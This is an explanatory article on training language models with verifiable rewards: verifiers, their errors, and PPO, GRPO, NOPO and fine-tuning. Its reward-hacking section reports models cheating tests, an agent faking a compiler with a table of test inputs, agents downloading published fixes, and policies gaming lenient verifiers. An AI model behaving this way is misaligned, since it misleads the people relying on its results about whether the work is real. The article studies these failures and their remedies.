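# Training language models for correct answers: reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards with PPO, GRPO and supervised fine-tuning

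## From training for preference to training for correctness

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and training adjusts the model to make right answers more likely. Developers apply RLVR to models that have already learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. The tasks are usually in mathematics or programming, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner.

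The checking program is called the verifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that is still common, a second neural network does this job and is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers can use the verifier's results to improve a model in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can train the model on the answers that pass. The reinforcement learning algorithms Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also use the answers that fail.

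### The language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever text already follows it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The whole output is called a completion, $y$. It includes the final answer and any working the model writes out beforehand, which is called the reasoning trace.

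In reinforcement learning a policy is whatever chooses the next action. Here the actions are tokens, so the policy is the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its billions of adjustable numbers. The probability of a full completion is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

SFT raises the probability of each token in a target text, given the tokens before it, and someone has to supply that text. Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a reward, a number that scores a completion the model wrote. Training data is on-policy if the current model sampled it, and off-policy if it came from a person, another model or an older version of the same model.

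Any training moves the model away from its starting point. The usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen reference copy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model favors text that was unlikely under the reference model. If only two completions were possible and training raised the probability of one from 0.25 to 0.5, the divergence would be about 0.14. Many training objectives subtract a multiple of it as a KL penalty.

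### A reward from preferences and a reward from a check

The preference recipe that later work started from is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote example answers, which the researchers used for SFT, and then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of many prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. On such pairs the researchers trained a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that turns a prompt and a response into one number, by minimizing

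$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 1 between two scores therefore amounts to a predicted 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. Only gaps matter. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss where it was, so the scale has no natural zero and no point on it means "correct".

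PPO then trained the language model to score well. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the reward was a fairly rough estimate. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on a group left out, the models predicted 69.6% of the choices. That is probably close to the limit set by human disagreement, but the models were still wrong on nearly a third of the pairs. Optimizing hard for such an estimate can produce text that scores well without being good, and the researchers added a KL penalty to limit this.

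A verifier returns something much simpler:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Nathan Lambert compares two prompts in *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models. One is a request to explain opportunity cost, and the reply has to be judged for clarity and completeness. The other is a request for the sum of all primes below 20, which can be scored by comparing the number in the reply with 77. Results that aren't text can be checked too. For models that operate a computer, *UI-Mate* (2026) describes verifiers that inspect the state of the machine after the model has finished. Each verifier has to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete.

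A verifier's reward is more accurate than one learned from preferences, but it is less detailed and applies to fewer tasks. The university lecture notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* say that a long, mostly sound solution with one slip at the end earns the same zero as an incoherent one. Checking only the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. Many requests have no answer that can be checked. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorized. Verifiers can also be exploited, although the same lecture notes say their signal "cannot be gamed". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a program can pass weak tests without being correct.

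### The reward and the algorithm are separate choices

Both kinds of training maximize the same expression,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The expression leaves open what $r$ is. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, ran PPO against a reward model and against a verifier, with the same clipping setting and, for their smaller model, the same learning rate. GRPO is just as indifferent. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with rule-based checks for mathematics and code, and in a later stage added preference reward models for general requests. So knowing that a developer used GRPO does not tell you where the reward came from. Lambert goes further and calls the clean distinction between the two rewards useful for teaching but rare in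 practice, since developers now mix them.

In 2022 PPO with a reward model became the standard way to train assistants on preferences. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 as a substitute for PPO that needed fewer computing resources, and at first ran it with a learned reward model too. Lambert and colleagues coined the name RLVR in November 2024 for a method they presented as a simplified form of earlier work on improving a model with its own correct answers. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that GRPO with a correctness check raised a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Many developers adopted this approach within the year. By 2026 RLVR was a routine part of building the strongest models, and its main use was shifting from mathematics problems to agents that work with tools over many steps.

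### One problem and eight answers

Take the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Since $360=2^3\cdot3^2\cdot5$, the answer is $4\cdot3\cdot2=24$. Suppose a model samples eight completions, and the verifier compares each final answer with 24.

| Completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 18 | 24 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 18 | 22 |
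| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the eight completions are correct. The success probability $p$ is the chance that one completion from the current policy is correct on this problem. The sample estimate is 0.25, which the arithmetic below treats as exact.

The average of this chance over a set of problems is pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, which for one problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p=0.25$, the chance of at least one correct answer is 68% with four attempts and 90% with eight.

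In a real evaluation nobody knows $p$, and putting the observed fraction into that formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most researchers now use. Sample $n$ completions, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ completions contains at least one of them:

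$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With $n=8$ and $c=2$, the estimates are 0.25 for one attempt, 0.79 for four and exactly 1 for eight. The estimator is right on average over many draws, but an estimate from a single small draw can be far off, as the last two are here. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

The two measures can differ widely. OpenAI's Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. For one problem they printed, a single sample passed the tests with probability 0.005, so at least one of 100 samples would pass about 39% of the time. The best temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, can also differ between the measures. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because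 more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

### The policy gradient for a 0/1 reward

Leave the KL penalty aside. The quantity to increase is the expected reward, and with a reward of 0 or 1 the expected reward on a problem is simply $p$:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=p$$

To improve the model, the training program needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that $J$ rises fastest. The sum runs over every possible completion, far too many to list. A standard identity gets around this. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, it is possible to write $\nabla\pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and then

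$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own completions, so a handful of samples is enough to estimate it. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced algorithms of this kind under the name REINFORCE. The derivation never differentiates $r$, so the reward can come from any program, such as a string comparison or a suite of software tests.

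The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes completion $y$ more likely, the same direction SFT would take with $y$ as its target. It is a sum over tokens, and every token in a completion gets the same multiplier, whether it belongs to a decisive step, a wasted one or a mistaken one. In the running example, completions 2 and 5 each contribute a term that makes that completion more likely, and the other six contribute nothing.

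If all eight had been wrong, the estimate would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no gradient, which may help explain an observation in Lambert's lecture that several sources think reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024 onward.

### Subtracting a baseline

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the verifier gave a reward of 11 for a correct answer and 10 for an incorrect one. Correct answers would still rank above incorrect ones, but each update would push strongly to raise the probability of the sampled completion, right or wrong. The effect of the difference between 11 and 10 would emerge only after a great many samples, once the effect of the shared 10 had canceled out.

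The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. What remains, $r-b$, is an estimate of the advantage: how much better the completion did than expected. The subtraction costs nothing on average, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The baseline $b$ can be moved outside the sum only if it does not depend on the completion. The Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradients* apply this rule at each token, where the baseline may depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on the token the model has just sampled.

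A toy case shows the effect on noise. Let one parameter $\theta$ control whether the model is right, with $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The true gradient is then $p(1-p)$. An estimate from one sample comes out as $(1-b)(1-p)$ when the answer is right and $bp$ when it is wrong. Its mean is $p(1-p)$ whatever $b$ is, and its variance is

$$p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$$

At $p=0.25$ the variance is 0.105 with no baseline and 0.047 with the expected reward, 0.25, as the baseline, a reduction of more than half for the same number of samples. The expected reward doesn't always help. In this toy case it gives a higher variance than no baseline once $p$ exceeds two thirds. It is still the common choice, and it makes the update easy to interpret, since completions that score above the expected reward become more likely and those that score below it become less likely.

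The expected reward is unknown, and training changes it. Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they limit each update. PPO usually trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward from a partly written completion. GRPO samples several completions for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate.

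## How answers are checked, and what happens when the check is wrong

The verifier scores each answer 0 or 1. If it gives a wrong answer a 1, the policy gradient update makes that answer more likely, just as it would a correct one. What a model learns from RLVR therefore depends on the verifier and the kinds of mistakes it makes.

### From a completion to a reward

Prompts for mathematics problems often include an instruction to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. If completion 2 in the running example ends with "Therefore 360 has $\boxed{24}$ positive divisors.", the verifier extracts 24 and discards everything else, including the reasoning trace. It then normalizes the answer by removing differences of notation, such as spaces, dollar signs and a final period, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer, 24. The simplest verifiers compare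 the two as strings of characters. Others also compare numerical values within a tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal, so that 24.0 and $4\cdot3\cdot2$ count as well. The reward is 1 if the test succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Each step can go wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used set-ups by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The share of rewritten answers that passed ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the set-ups were configurations of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Most causes were trivial. For the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and an expression that passed could fail when a period was added after it. Models do not produce all these variants equally often,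 so the figures are not error rates for real training runs. But they show that whether a correct answer passes can depend heavily on the checker's configuration, which research papers seldom report.

Xin also found wrong answers that passed. One verifier accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference answer, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it could process when the reference was 10,000 or more.

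### Programs, proofs and stated constraints

To check code, a verifier runs the model's program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If the tests are sound, a program that fails is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. MBPP, a popular set of short Python exercises, has only about three tests per task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment on HumanEval, the problem set that Chen and colleagues built for Codex. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured pass@k fell by as much as 28.9%.

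A proof checker such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a pass establishes that the formal statement is true, but not that it matches the question. If someone wrote the running example in Lean and forgot the word "positive", the number of divisors would be 48, because negative divisors such as $-1$ and $-2$ would also count, and the checker would accept a proof that the answer is 48. This kind of error is common. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey produced 4,833 findings in five Lean benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

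Some verifiers check constraints stated in the task. A program doesn't need the solution to a logic puzzle to check that an answer has the right format and uses only permitted values. An answer that breaks a constraint is wrong, but one that satisfies them all is certain to be right only if the constraints define the whole task.

Tasks with several requirements also allow partial credit. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt whose response must consist of three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements scores 2/3 instead of 0. A language model judges each requirement separately, and averaging the $K$ judgments reduces noise. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, or 0.083 for three requirements, compared with up to 0.25 for a single overall verdict.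 However, because incomplete responses now receive some reward, a model can raise its reward by meeting the easy requirements and ignoring the hard one. Checklist rewards raised accuracy by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following that programs can score exactly.

A model receives a format reward when it presents its answer in the required format, for instance in a box. This makes extraction more reliable but does not check whether the answer is correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a format reward alone to simulate a verifier that has stopped working.

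### How often verifiers are wrong

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Rule-based mathematics verifiers mostly produce false negatives. For example, a rule that doesn't convert units will not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. If the verifier accepts 86% of correct answers and its errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the two correct completions in the running example gets no reward.

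The problem grows as models improve, because harder questions tend to have more complicated answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false negatives to ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses *TinyV* examined were correct.

Tests for code mostly err in the other direction. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared several checks that take little compute with the true results.

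| Task set | Check | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Constraints | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model judging itself | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The tests for LiveCodeBench and TACO caught nearly the same share of wrong programs, but an accepted program was far more likely to be wrong on TACO. The model seldom solves TACO problems, so few of the programs that pass are correct. The running example resembles LiveCodeBench. If a verifier accepts 10.8% of wrong answers, an average of 0.65 of the six wrong completions pass along with the two correct ones, and about a quarter of the passes are wrong. If only one completion in sixteen were correct, 62% of the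 same verifier's passes would be wrong. False positives therefore do the most damage on hard problems, and GRPO compounds this by giving extra weight to an accepted answer when few others in its group pass.

The reference can also be at fault. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

### Language models as verifiers

A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the question, the response and usually a reference answer, and returns a verdict. It can recognize that 180 minutes and 3 hours are the same answer. Developers can also use one where no exact check exists, as Dash and colleagues did with their checklists, and this is how RLVR is spreading to medicine, science and open-ended writing. But the reward then comes from a neural network again, with the weaknesses of the reward models in RLHF.

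On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Researchers also got model judges to approve responses that consisted only of a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of such responses and GPT-4o approved 14.6%.

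Huang and colleagues studied how such weaknesses affect training. They first combined the two kinds of verifier, calling a small language model only when the rules rejected an answer. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% but increased training time by 25.7%. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers more accurately. Its accuracy on a fixed set of answers improved, but after about 450 training iterations the reward suddenly climbed while the quality of the answers, as scored by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a verifier will be once a model is training against it.

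The verifier's design mattered. A verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores throughout training. Huang and colleagues think that when a verifier does write out its reasoning, an adversarial answer can steer that reasoning.

When the policy judges its own work, it can raise the reward even more easily by becoming a more lenient judge. Dash and colleagues trained a model this way without safeguards, and its IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps as it began approving almost everything. They needed labeled examples and a penalty on indiscriminate approval to prevent this.

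Another substitute for a reference answer is a majority vote among the samples. In the running example, 18 and 24 tie with two votes each. If the tie went to 18, the two wrong completions with that answer would earn 1, the two correct ones would earn 0, and the other four would still correctly earn 0. Because a wrong majority answer still gives the right reward to other wrong answers, voting works better at first than one might expect. In one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The advantage doesn't last, and in a longer run that Gupta and Joshi describe, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

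### Random errors and exploitable errors

Let $\rho^-$ be the chance that the verifier rejects a correct answer, and $\rho^+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If nothing else about the answer matters, a correct completion earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline leaves only the gap between them:

$$J=1-\rho^--\rho^+$$

At $p=0.25$, a perfect verifier gives correct completions an average advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones $-0.25$. With a false-negative rate of $\rho^-=0.14$ and no false positives, $J$ is 0.86, and the advantages shrink to 0.645 and $-0.215$ but keep their signs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes from this that random noise mainly slows learning as long as $J$ is positive. If $J$ is zero, the rewards provide no learning signal, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

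Experiments partly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a PPO experiment that flipped the reward on 40% of questions, so that $J$ was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower progress. Some Qwen models have improved on this benchmark even with random rewards, so their tolerance is weak evidence about noise in general. The effect of noise also depends on how the errors are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

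Those experiments drew new random noise each time the model attempted a problem, and the paper notes that they do not model errors a verifier makes consistently. Real verifiers make such errors. For example, an incorrect program that passes weak tests will pass them every time, and a model can learn to produce more programs like it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built consistent errors into a verifier for decimal arithmetic and used it to train two small models with a variant of GRPO.

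Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Systematic false positives were much worse. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. A 10% tolerance, for example, would accept the answer of 22 from completion 8 in the running example. Within about 50 steps, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the rewards no longer distinguished good answers from bad and the model stopped improving.

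Other verifiers accepted any response that contained a certain word. Clean training ended at 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi. Training ended at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and at 0.6% when it was "python". The models could put "Certainly!" in front of a normal solution, but to include "python" they wrote code and made up its output, which is an unreliable way to do arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how often the model already shows the rewarded behavior and on whether that behavior goes with correct answers. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. For example, a version that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results.

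Wrong reference answers fall between the two cases, since the model cannot trigger them but they don't average out. When researchers replaced reference answers with a model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The training reward may stay high despite such errors. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the reference answers for up to 90% of training problems, and a Llama model earned almost as much reward as with correct ones. It was probably memorizing the answers, because its accuracy on new problems dropped once half or more of them were wrong.

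### Learning only from failures

An answer that fails a public test or a partial constraint is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. Xu and colleagues call such checks one-sided. In November 2026 they proposed Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), a training method for these checks that makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones.

For a rejected completion $y$, let $\Delta=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the change in its log probability since the start of training. NOPO minimizes

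$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{\kappa}\log\!\big(1+e^{\kappa\Delta}\big)$$

averaged over the group, with accepted completions counting as zero. Here $c$ is the number of accepted completions among the $G$ sampled for the problem, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Leaving aside $c/G$, the push against a rejected completion has strength $2\sigma(\kappa\Delta)$. This is 1 at the start, when $\Delta=0$, and has fallen to 0.24 by the time $\kappa\Delta=-2$, so the method stops pushing down answers that have already become unlikely. The factor $c/G$ deals with another difficulty. Making some answers less likely must make others more likely, and if every sampled answer failed, nothing indicates which ones those should be. NOPO then skips the problem.

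In the running example, the verifier that accepts anything within 10% of 24 passes completions 2, 5 and 8. GRPO would reinforce all three, including the wrong answer 22. NOPO lowers the probability of the other five, with weight 3/8, and does not reinforce the three that passed.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests with public tests as the reward. The percentages of problems solved were:

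| Attempts allowed | 1 | 16 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO was far better than NOPO when the model had a single attempt, even though about a fifth of the passing programs were wrong when training began. NOPO hardly improved single attempts, and made them slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, but it did much better than GRPO when the model had many attempts. Its gains also carried over better to three other sets of programming problems, where the model solved 29.5% with 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% before training. NOPO was weakest where the check caught few mistakes. On OlympiadBench, where a model judged its own answers, the larger Qwen3-8B did slightly better with GRPO.

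These results favor GRPO for a user who reads one answer. NOPO is attractive when a user can draw many answers and pick out a correct one, but picking requires a better verifier than the one used in training. Xu and colleagues have tested NOPO only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Reward hacking

Not every false positive leads to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small coding model on MBPP twice, once with the original tests as the reward and once with a set of about 105 tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, and most of the rest failed the larger set for reasons that were not clearly the program's fault. Yet the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart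 on new problems. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and the share of false positives did not grow during training. The training lasted only 400 steps, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

The outcome is different when a model can take a deliberate shortcut. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with loopholes. They then gave it tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. It cheated 38% of the time, up from 3% before training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, trained with RLVR, did so in 13.9%. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but its result is consistent with the first study.

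How often current models hack rewards varies enormously with the opportunity. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents to be reward hacking, often when the agent had recognized that its result was invalid. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) recorded at least one attempt on 18 of 20 programming tasks, and more models tended to make attempts on harder tasks. It considers the problems reported earlier in Anthropic's Claude models resolved in recent versions. Neither figure estimates how often reward hacking occurs in ordinary use.

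*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate what coding agents have built. The agents were given 30 large projects, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but in the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, a broad use of the term because the gap also includes features that fail to work together.

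Models that learn to cheat on one task can also cheat on others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to hack a simple number game also hacked LeetCode programming problems, in up to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by MacDiarmid reported that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become broadly misaligned, behaving badly in situations unrelated to the tests. Zhang points out that this result depends on the model's behavior amounting to cheating. There is no evidence that rewarding a buggy program that happens to pass has the same effect.

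### Remedies

The easiest repairs are to the verifier itself. *TinyV* adds a small model that rechecks only the answers rejected by rules. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, though Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how many wrong answers the small model accepts. For code, developers can find weak tests before training by sampling a few programs and running them against a larger test set. Zhang found that this predicted well where false positives would occur, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. Better tests made scores more accurate but, in that experiment, hardly improved the model. Tests written by language models also need checking. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests meant to close loopholes were defective and rejected the reference solution.

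If the error rates are known, training can correct for them mathematically. With real verifiers, this correction has added 1.2 to 6.7 points. It failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and nobody has tested it against errors that a model can exploit. Egashira and colleagues instead used an accurate verifier on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the plateaus, but to prevent collapse they had to use it on every second step, and the models usually kept the behavior that triggered the false positives.

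Developers can close the loopholes that let agents cheat, but only those that someone has thought of. The Chinese company Xiaomi found that its MiMo models, when asked to repair a bug, sometimes downloaded the published fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes countering this with training data about proper conduct, environments without leaked solutions, attempts to break the tests before training, and audits throughout. In a benchmark that Gupta and Joshi cite, securing the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks.

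Attempts to change the model's attitude to reward hacking have worked less well. Asking for valid results reduced hacking in *BAITBENCH* by only 6.2 percentage points. Khursheed and colleagues first trained their model on principles that included never gaming an evaluation. It still learned to cheat on coding tasks, although it cheated less on tasks unlike those in training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests the opposite approach, teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable so that it might hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. Training on about 56,000 documents with that message did not prevent the wider misalignment.

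The evidence for all these remedies is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each tested it on one task or a few models. They found no remedy that works against every kind of error.

### A correct answer from bad reasoning

Even a verifier that is always right about the answer does not check the reasoning behind it. Asked how many divisors 360 has, a model could write that $360=3\cdot4\cdot5\cdot6$ is a product of four numbers, that four numbers can be ordered in $4!=24$ ways, and that 360 therefore has 24 divisors. The argument is nonsense, but the answer is correct, so the reward is 1 and training makes every step of the argument more likely.

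Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which a model must work out a general rule from examples, but the verifier checks only whether it classifies the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with RLVR listed the classifications instead of giving a rule. Testing each proposed rule on an equivalent version of the problem prevented this. Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama models that reached full training reward fastest often gave correct answers that their reasoning did not support, and did poorly on new problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning made the reasoning sounder and improved the results.

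A process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, addresses the problem directly, but it is another learned judge. When researchers trained a policy against one with GRPO, rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the gain had come from wording. In another experiment, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a process reward model as the only reward, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. They avoided this by making the correctness check the main reward and using the process reward model only when every completion for a problem had failed.

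## Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions

The simplest way to use a verifier is to discard the answers that fail and train the model to imitate the ones that pass. SFT does this with the same loss it uses for any other text. For a target solution $y^*$ to a problem $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

A target token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model already gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. The model computes these probabilities from scores it gives to every possible next token. If the target token has probability $q$, a training step raises its score in proportion to $1-q$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The target token therefore counts as the only right one, even where another would do as well. In the running example,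 for instance, a good solution could begin by factoring 360 or by listing pairs of numbers whose product is 360.

### Where the solutions come from

Target solutions can come from a dataset, a stronger model or the model itself. Many mathematics datasets include worked solutions written by people or generated by a program. Such solutions are scarce for long tasks like researching a question on the web, because human demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems for these tasks, describes two substitutes. One is distillation, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger model's reasoning traces. The other is to train a model repeatedly on its own output, which in RLVR means the samples that the verifier accepts.

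Solutions from a dataset or a stronger model can contain a method that the model would never have produced on its own. But these solutions are off-policy and include steps and wording to which the model assigns very low probability, and SFT's gradients are largest on those tokens. The model's own samples are much more likely under its own distribution, but none are accepted for a problem it never solves.

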